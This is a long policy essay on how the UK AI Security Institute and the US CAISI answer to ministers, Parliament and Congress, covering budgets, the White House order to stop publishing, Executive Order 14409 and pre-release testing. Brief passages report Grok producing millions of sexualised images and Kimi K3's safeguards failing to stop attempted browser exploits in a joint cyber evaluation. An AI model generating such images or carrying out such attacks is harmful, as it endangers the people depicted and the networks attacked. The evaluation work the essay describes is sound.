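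Choices about values should remain with politicians, so staff need to be careful about how they describe their findings. They can report that a model completed an attack in 12 of 12 attempts, and ministers can decide whether that danger is acceptable. If staff call the model "too dangerous to release", they have made part of that decision themselves. AISI's policy of not declaring models safe helps keep the two roles separate.

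A clear objective would help legislators judge whether the money is well spent. AISI's original mission to "minimise surprise" doesn't help much with this, because surprises that did not happen are hard to count. Emergencies are less of a concern, because an adviser can warn ministers at any time and leave them to use whatever powers they have.

Publication is the most important condition for an adviser, because Tucker's alternative to delegation is for experts to publish their advice. If officials advise the President's staff in secret, politicians can claim expert support that nobody can check, or ignore a warning that nobody else has heard. AISI still publishes many of its findings and methods. The American centre had stopped publishing research by the autumn of 2026, so it did not meet this condition.

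### An institute that can block a release

If an institute could refuse permission to release a model, the developer and its potential customers would have to obey, and all the conditions would apply.

Most people would agree that a model should not help an amateur spread a disease, but they may disagree about how much of that risk justifies withholding a model that also helps chemists and finds security holes. Tucker sees a similar difference between preventing financial crises, which has wide support, and environmental policy, on which Americans are divided. According to CNN, Congress has debated AI regulation but passed no general law. An institute would therefore have little settled policy to apply.

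Independence could make the government's promises to developers more credible. Like Majone's power company, a developer has to spend heavily before it knows whether the government will let it sell the product. A minister might approve a favoured company's model just before an election, or obstruct a company that had quarrelled with the government. In 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its technology, according to The Daily Signal. If an official who answered to the same President then blocked one of Anthropic's models, the company would have reason to doubt that the decision was technical.

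Blocking a model with strong hacking skills could protect a hospital with weak defences, but also keep the model from a company that wants to repair its own software. Tests cannot show whose interests should come first. Tucker's approach to financial stability suggests a partial answer. Elected politicians would approve how severe a shock the banking system must be able to withstand, and a central bank would work to that standard. Legislators could likewise decide how much help a model may give an attacker, and leave the institute to measure it. But without a common scale for how well defended a computer network is, they would struggle to write a limit that testers could apply consistently.

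**Reasons and secrecy.** An institute could not safely publish every detail of how a model helped someone make a pathogen. Tucker describes a similar problem in banking. Supervisors often refuse to disclose a bank's condition, so nobody can judge their work until the bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime. Judges or legislators with security clearance could examine the secret evidence against a model, but the institute would still need to publish its general standards. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the government had withheld models and allowed their return under Executive Order 14409 without explaining what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe.

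Before imposing a ban, the institute should consider less drastic measures, such as release to selected users, which is how Anthropic introduced Mythos. Tucker wants courts to look more closely at an agency's decisions when basic rights are at stake. He also objects to letting one person decide, as at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so CAISI would need a committee instead of its single director.

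If a test revealed an urgent danger that the legislature had not foreseen, under Tucker's rules elected politicians would temporarily extend the institute's powers, and the staff would not stretch those powers on their own initiative. Majone's German example suggests that a minister should be able to reverse a refusal, but only publicly and after hearing a second expert opinion.

A legislature could write most of these conditions into law, although the public may take longer to agree on acceptable risk than the legislature takes to pass an act. A minister who simply gave AISI or CAISI a veto would meet few of them. Winfree's objection is therefore much stronger against a future licensing body than against the institute it was aimed at.

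### Does the industry control the institutes?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over a public body that the body serves the industry instead of the public. Winfree feared that large technology companies would use the institute to hold back competitors. Strict rules can hold back smaller companies because large ones can more easily afford lawyers and lengthy tests.

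Critics of the Trump administration also worry about industry influence. Tech Policy Press described the institute's conversion into CAISI in 2025 as unsurprising at a time when technology companies were already benefiting from government. It pointed to their chief executives' front-row seats at Trump's inauguration and to a Republican attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Like Winfree, these critics expect the companies to benefit at the public's expense, but he worried that big companies would get rules that suited them, whereas they worry that companies will face too few rules.

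Winfree's mechanism did not fit the 2024 institute, which had no rules to enforce. The companies' support for a permanent institute is also ambiguous evidence. They might have wanted a tester they could influence, but they would also have benefited from an honest one whose reports customers trusted.

A voluntary institute is more exposed to influence from developers, because it depends on them for access to their models and competes with them for staff. CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation also makes it partly the industry's advocate. Both institutes have still reported serious flaws in leading models, but if staff dropped an embarrassing finding to protect their access, outsiders would probably never know.

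A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would have government-sponsored research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under Executive Order 14409. Federal officials would still make the final decision. These centres do not rely on money from the developers, because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. Using them would reduce financial conflicts of interest, but they would still need the companies' cooperation to test closed models.

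### Are the institutes too weak, and too close to ministers?

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing needs a legal power to block releases, and Transformer sees CAISI's lack of authority as a problem. This contradicts Winfree, who wrote of the US institute's "sweeping ambitions". The facts about its formal powers support the critics who call it weak. But giving the institutes the powers these critics want would also strengthen the democratic objection. Anyone who asks for a veto should therefore say who would set its limits and who could overrule it.

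The institutes' closeness to ministers can make them more accountable to voters, but it is harmful when politicians use it to hide the institutes' work. Tucker thinks an agency under a president's daily influence has some "democratic cover", because voters can punish the president for what it does. But CNN reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that the White House had a public notice removed from the US agency's website within days. The White House reportedly said the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. A president is entitled to reject an agency's advice or change its policy, but voters cannot judge that choice if they never learn what the agency was doing.

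Majone argues that independence and accountability can support each other. A safety institute would serve both if its staff wrote their findings without political approval, while ministers decided what to do and explained any decision to ignore a warning. This would make the findings harder to manipulate and keep ministers responsible for the policy.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and limited government, shares some of Winfree's concern. It thinks the federal government is expanding its ability to evaluate AI faster than it is writing rules for those evaluations. It wants Congress to renew the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and use it to settle how agencies coordinate, report on and fund their work. This would address the complaint about missing authority more directly than Winfree's advice to reject a law for the institute.

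### Should the public help to choose the risks?

Even if ministers control an institute properly, the public may have no say in which dangers it studies. Kyle, for example, announced AISI's move away from bias before explaining it to Parliament. Someone who had lost a job opportunity because of a biased system had no obvious way to argue against the change beforehand. Voters can punish the government at an election, but few will base their vote on what a small laboratory studies.

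Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, argue that a democracy needs open competition over both its leaders and its policies. They were disputing Majone's view of the European Union, but their point also applies to the institutes. Good test results cannot show that the government chose the right risks to test for. Opposition parties and campaigners need a real chance to propose other priorities.

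Majone (2018) is more sceptical about public participation, warning that it does not necessarily make a decision legitimate and may increase conflict. Majone thinks deliberation works well when people are looking for a solution that benefits everyone, but badly when they are dividing gains and losses, as in the European Union's long-running arguments over farm subsidies. An institute with a fixed budget faces the second kind of choice, because money spent on studying bias cannot be spent on studying biological weapons.

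That makes consensus unlikely, but it does not justify letting officials make the choice quietly. By Majone's own earlier argument, elected politicians should settle conflicts between values in the open. The political scientist Vivien Schmidt adds a third standard to Scharpf's two, based on how well a government works with the people while it is making a decision. A minister could meet that standard by publishing the proposed priorities, inviting objections and answering them before the budget is fixed. This would not require a vote on every test. The public reporting process that British ministers proposed in 2023 would also have let people tell AISI about harms its staff had not thought to test for. People outside government cannot judge a classified weapons test, but they do not need secret information to say whether an institute should spend more of its time on bias, fraud or biological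 weapons.

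## How do Parliament and Congress oversee the institutes?

Voters can control AISI and CAISI only indirectly. Testers answer to a director, the director to a department, the department to a minister or cabinet secretary, and the minister or secretary to the legislature. Legislators can vote on funding, question witnesses, demand documents and ask for audits. These tools work best when an institute publishes its results, but in June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing them.

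### From AISI's testers to Parliament

Since AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, its directors have answered to ministers there, who must take questions in Parliament.

MPs approve each department's spending every year, but they vote on large totals. AISI's £66 million a year is a small part of one of these totals, so an MP who wanted to change it would have little chance of getting a separate vote. In practice, the Treasury and other ministers decide how much AISI gets.

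Commons committees can call witnesses and publish reports. Each usually oversees one department, so the July reorganisation may have moved AISI away from the MPs who know it best. Ministers also choose when to tell committees about AISI. Kyle took ten days to write to the science committee's chair about AISI's new name, while Burnham read part of the directors' warning to a committee within a day.

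The National Audit Office, which examines departments' spending on Parliament's behalf, can investigate whether a programme is worth its cost. An auditor could check how far in advance developers hand over their models to AISI and how many of AISI's warnings they act on. Members of the public can also request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but a department may withhold them to protect national security or a company's commercial interests, and AISI's test results often involve both.

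### Questions to ministers

MPs can send ministers written questions, and the government publishes the answers. In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied eight days later that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" and that existing regulators were best placed to do it. Clark did not mention AISI or say whether the government planned to give it statutory powers, though the reply could be read as implying that it did not.

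In March 2026 an MP asked how AISI receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous AI systems in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. According to Parallel Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that AISI worked closely with developers, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many of the weaknesses it found, and that it shared its insights with other departments. He did not say how a power company's report of an incident would reach AISI, although the institute was expected to use incident reports under its founding paper.

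MPs can press a minister harder in the Commons chamber, where they can respond to an answer at once. Westminster Brief reproduces an exchange of 20 May 2026 in which one MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, given warnings that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that the voluntary commitments came on top of existing rules covering AI at the point of use and new powers over chatbots that ministers had taken in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

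Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said AISI's testing of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan said some of the images were illegal, the government would enforce the law, and it was having "ongoing conversations on further policy".

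AISI could not have stopped xAI from releasing Grok whatever it had found, so Dodds's example doesn't show that AISI tested badly. But Narayan did not say whether AISI had tested Grok's ability to make images, or what it had told the company, and an MP would need to know both to judge the institute's work. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the government's AI bill was, Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75% of the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

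In the exchange, Narayan did tell MPs that AISI had worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including with Anthropic on Mythos. But a minister who gives a vague answer risks little more than another question, and ministers had given vague answers about legal powers for AISI in both years.

### CAISI's chain and its budget

American voters elect the President and Congress separately. CAISI's testers work under its acting director, Arvind Raman, who answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who answers to the President. Congress can remove a cabinet secretary only by impeachment, so it oversees CAISI mainly through funding, hearings and requests for information.

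Congress gave the institute its first $10 million for the 2024 budget year, which ended that September. In March 2025 it passed a law extending the previous year's arrangements until the end of September instead of writing a new budget, according to the *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation. NIST had asked a year earlier for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing.

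For 2026, Congress's explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The Commerce Department could therefore have given CAISI less than $10 million without departing from the statement. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same force as its 2024 predecessor. The usual account is that Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI. House members used these figures in a letter asking for full funding in 2027 (ARI, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

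CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The table compares this funding with later proposals.

| Budget year | Amount for the institute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Provided by Congress |
| 2025 | $10 million | Carried over from 2024 |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Provided by Congress; CAISI received $10 million |
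| 2027 | $27 million | Requested by Trump |
| Each year under Obernolte's bill | $20 million | Proposed in the House |

The budget for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million in 2026, even though the agency's main research account grew by $392 million, by Federal Budget IQ's count. Figures from NIST (2026) show that this growth came entirely from $405.3 million for projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them outside the agency. CAISI's funding therefore held up slightly better than that of the laboratories around it, although it had far more to do than in 2024.

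### Two House hearings

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, discussed CAISI at two House hearings in 2026. At the first, on 14 January, Jay Obernolte praised the centre's report on DeepSeek and asked whether Congress should write the centre into law. MeriTalk reported that Kratsios agreed, but *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026) does not show him directly saying whether Congress should act. He called CAISI "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" and wanted it to focus on standards.

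Kratsios was also an imperfect witness because he set policy for CAISI at the time but did not run it. When Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked him to commit to protecting NIST's manufacturing programmes, he replied that they belonged to the Commerce Department and that he would like to talk to Lutnick's team. He could have given the same reply to a member who asked why CAISI had tested one model and not another.

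At the second hearing, on 22 July, Kratsios told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He had proposed an amendment for that sum when his committee considered his bill in June, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

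This was a useful admission from the White House, but it did not add to CAISI's budget, which the appropriations committees set, not Obernolte's. Kratsios was less open about other money. *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (2026), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, accuses him of deliberately avoiding questions, at the same hearing, about a plan to use National Science Foundation funds for his own office's priorities. Lofgren and a colleague followed up with a letter in August.

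### The order to stop publishing

By the July hearing, CAISI had been under orders for more than six weeks not to publish its reports on AI models. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to the Journal's account, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause public reports while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

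According to the Journal, officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The concern is reasonable, because a report naming the best model for breaking into networks could help an attacker choose one. The executive order had also told three other agencies to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Officials had some reason to settle those rules before CAISI published more.

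The concern applies less well to much of what CAISI had already published. In 2024, under its old name, it had released the results of its joint test with the British institute. Since then it had published evaluations of several Chinese models:

- DeepSeek's models, in September 2025;
- Kimi K2 Thinking, from the company Moonshot AI, which CAISI evaluated in November 2025 and judged the most capable Chinese model at its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*;
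- DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

Anyone could download these models, so an attacker could try them without CAISI's help. A hospital or bank deciding whether to use one had more to lose than an attacker did if the centre said nothing about them.

Security may not have been the only motive. Some officials told the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, but did not confirm or explain the instruction.

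It was the third intervention in three months. Transformer lists it after the removal of Collin Burns in April and the deletion in May of a Commerce Department page about CAISI's new testing agreements. Visitors to the page found only an error message, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

### Letters from Congress

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He agreed with the administration about protecting infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued for publication on the grounds that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products and that open findings were useful to other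 researchers.

Budd's letter was mild. He set no deadline and did not ask to see the instruction or the unpublished results. His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), was more direct. He addressed the letter to the two White House officials, who were probably the ones able to reverse the decision, and only sent a copy to Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI.

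Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons for removing CAISI's directors, deleting the page and blocking the reports, and wanted answers by 1 September. He also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's AI action plan, CAISI was supposed to do that research and publish the results "as appropriate".

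ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Budd had raised the matter seven weeks before Khanna and within three weeks of the news. Members of both parties objected. Their letters could not compel an answer, and Khanna, as a member of the minority party, could not issue a subpoena alone. The White House had much stronger control over CAISI than Congress did. It had stopped the reports with an instruction that Budd learned about from a newspaper.

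In mid-June, before either letter, the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, described Congress as "missing in action". Its *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Congress could hold investigations, pay for more government expertise and set up an independent testing authority. Congress could also make part of the Commerce Department's money conditional on publication. This would put more pressure on the department than a letter, but it would require a spending act, which the President can veto.

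### A partial return to publishing

On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. CAISI updated the evaluation in August. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes tested the model on The Last Ones, AISI's older practice network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

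The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is one in which an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

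The text gives average results for the best American models without naming them, so readers can learn how far a Chinese model lagged behind but not which American product was the most dangerous. The evaluation covered only hacking. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. An ordinary user might care more about that manipulation than about attacks on browsers.

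By November the centre had not resumed regular publication, and the White House had not explained which results it would allow the centre to release. The Associated Press still reported that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstated the case, given the Kimi K3 report and the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released with the centre's help in October.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) continued to publish throughout. In July 2026 it released results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and said it would test Kimi K3 once Moonshot AI published the model's weights. Parliament therefore had more information about its institute's work than Congress did, even though its questions to ministers had achieved little. Parliament could lose this advantage, because ministers could change AISI's publication policy as easily as the White House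 changed CAISI's.

### Overseeing secret results

Some of the information a legislature needs isn't secret. CAISI has already disclosed how many evaluations it had completed by May 2026, which doesn't help attackers. It could also tell Congress how many models it received before release, how long it had to test them, how many serious weaknesses it found and how many of those the developers fixed. The name of the official who blocked a report, and the reason, are usually no more sensitive than these figures.

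Secrecy does more harm when legislators want to judge the tests themselves, because without the results they can't tell whether CAISI missed a danger or whether officials ignored or softened a warning. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but a senator who learned in one that the White House had dismissed a serious finding could not tell voters what the finding was, so voters would have to trust the senator's judgement, as they already have to trust the President's.

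Requests from outside government have not filled the gap. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies for records of the testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Days later the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

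An audit could solve part of the problem, because the Commerce Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can both examine classified files and publish their conclusions in general terms. They could establish whether CAISI's findings reached the officials who needed them and whether anyone altered them on the way. Budd and Khanna relied on press reports and official documents, and neither cited an audit of the centre. However, audits usually take many months, and a developer might replace a model before an auditor reported on how officials had handled a warning about it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

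## Is government testing before release still voluntary in the United States?

No federal law requires a company to let the government test an AI model before releasing it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, only asks developers to cooperate. But ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and critics on the left and right concluded that companies now need the government's permission. Even if companies can't refuse testing, the experts who do it may have no say in what happens to the models.

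### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The testing in the order covers hacking, but not other dangers such as biological weapons. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, Pentagon officials and the head of CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks.

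Because the test is classified, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that they would probably have to ask the government.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model still in development is covered;
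- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government.

The window is the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, as Latham & Watkins point out. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public in November, officials could have it from 1 September. Some reports, including WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, wrongly describe the window as the 30 days before public release.

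The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' head start may last. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a model could therefore remain available only to trusted partners indefinitely. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find, and it gives them no power to extend the 30 days or refuse a release.

Tom's Hardware cites reports that an earlier, unsigned draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. A later version asked for access 90 days ahead, but Trump shelved it in May. Politico called the cut to 30 days the industry's "latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Anonymous White House sources told Politico that the administration had split into three camps, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Pete Hegseth wanted tighter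 restrictions on models such as Mythos, while David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, put innovation first. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to offer the government a first look voluntarily, and the order largely follows their approach.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't cite that section as their authority for licensing models, but they can still use powers they hold under other laws, which the order expressly preserves. These include the Commerce Department's power to control exports, which it used against Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the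 order. The actions did contradict the order's stated purpose, but they may not have contradicted its wording.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was finished but gave no details of how the government would measure models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Officials briefed invited companies the next day. The order had told officials to design the framework with developers, but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had at least discussed the tests at the White House the week before.

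Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In a letter dated 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News, and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The order requires secrecy for the hacking test but not for the framework, so the administration chose to withhold the rest.

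This secrecy makes it harder for a company to choose freely. A small developer that hasn't seen the terms can't judge whether joining is worthwhile or what it might lose by staying out. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. The public also can't easily tell whether a company has skipped the review, because the government hasn't said which models the review covers.

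### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

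On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that he did not say what powers it would have. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

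The Force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But its leaders warned companies that late reporting of incidents and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and a vice-chair of the Force, is responsible for building a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

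The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to check that its models are safe |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
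| End of 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

A company could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there are no penalties for missing the deadlines. The companies will also pay the auditors who examine them, whereas government testers depend on companies for access but not for payment.

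The administration may give the industry more of this work. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let companies set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards.

### Evidence that developers cannot refuse

The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the review has become compulsory. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it launched the model for a small group of partners instead and told the government who they were. Altman publicly called this "bad news". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that he told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

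According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The public wait lasted about two weeks. A company that delays a product at the government's request and releases it more widely when officials agree is behaving much as it would under a licensing law.

OpenAI also had a recent example of what the government could do in the export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could spread to other developers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees them as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the supposedly voluntary programme a system of involuntary preapproval.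 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the newsletter Transformer, called the result the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Transformer said in December that a licensing bill would formalise current practice.

Government contracts are another source of pressure, because a company with a large defence contract has reason to hesitate before refusing a request from the same administration. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others signed agreements with the Pentagon while Hegseth was in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. That dispute was not about testing, so it is weaker evidence than the GPT-5.6 case.

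Refusing could also damage a company's reputation. The law firm Ropes & Gray predicted that if most developers joined, the order's review could become part of what people expect of a careful company, and those that stayed out could face informal pressure. They might also miss a benefit. Just Security reported that another law firm, A&O Shearman, advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

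### Evidence that developers can still refuse

The legal position favours the companies. Just Security argues that the administration could not have made the review compulsory without authority from an existing law or a new one, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Latham & Watkins called the order "light-touch" and told clients that it imposed no obligations on developers. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also suggested that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's model might affect companies' willingness to comply.

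Some of the cooperation seems willing. According to Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations. Just Security thinks the largest developers benefit from a partnership with the government because they gain public credibility and help write rules that smaller competitors must follow. The motives are mixed, though. Sources at leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating, and *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that developers saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

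There is also no public example of a developer suffering consequences for refusing a test. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI, which had apparently tested one of the suspended models days before the suspension. The suspension therefore shows that the government can remove a model from the market, but not that it punishes companies for refusing a review. OpenAI agreed to the government's request over GPT-5.6, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused.

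Events since August give the critics less support. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and no public account describes officials holding either model back. Anthropic postponed a frontier model by six weeks, but the company announced the delay itself. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), it wanted time to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could delay the model further if he was not satisfied by January. The company also called for federal pauses in AI training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted officials to leave it alone.

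The clearest cases of pressure date from June and July, before the framework existed. The lack of equally clear cases since then could mean that the review really is voluntary, or that companies now settle their release plans with officials in private. No developer has publicly said that it skipped the review.

Companies can legally refuse testing, but refusing looks risky for the few whose models have strong hacking abilities, because the government can act against a model after release and has no public rules for when it will. Other developers probably have more freedom, since the government may not consider their models worth testing. A company can also work with the government without accepting every arrangement. Microsoft, for example, agreed in May to let CAISI test its models but did not sign the September accord.

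### Testers and political appointees

CAISI is not the body that companies would be defying if they refused. The table shows how small its known role is.

| Arrangement | Who is in charge | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Classified hacking test | NSA director decides which models are covered | Not named; officials must consult the head of NIST, its parent agency, on the design |
| August framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA led its design | Not public; officials had to consult the head of NIST |
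| September accord | The six companies, in talks with the Super Intelligence Force | None in the published commitments |
| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton and three vice-chairs | None of its leaders comes from CAISI |

The Commerce Department declined to answer questions about CAISI's absence from the order, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The head of NIST has a say in how the test works, but is not among the officials the NSA director must consult before deciding that a model is covered. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, so CAISI's earlier work may have influenced it. NIST still assigns CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations", which would leave the classified hacking test to others.

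The NSA has its own technical experts, and its director may rely heavily on their results. Ropes & Gray thought it significant that the order gave the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Because the threshold is secret, people outside the process can't comment on it, as the public usually can when federal agencies set standards.

The President's appointees hold the power over releases. Lutnick signed the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its models, and the NSA director decides which models the order covers. These officials answer to an elected President, which weakens the claim that unelected testers have taken control of AI. But Congress has not passed a law defining when the appointees may hold back a model, and voters can't see the standards they apply.

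The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one party's national committee but not the other's, or delaying a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Because there are no public rules, such favouritism would be hard to detect. Published test results would help, because officials who held back one model and approved a similar one would have to explain the difference. CAISI could have provided such results, but the White House told it to stop publishing its reports.

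## Can an institute narrow what AI may be used for?

A government that holds back a model prevents all of its uses at once. Some critics fear that the institutes' tests will instead gradually reduce what people can do with models already on sale. To narrow the permitted uses, an institute would have to influence the law, a developer's terms of use or a model's safeguards.

### Who decides what AI may be used for

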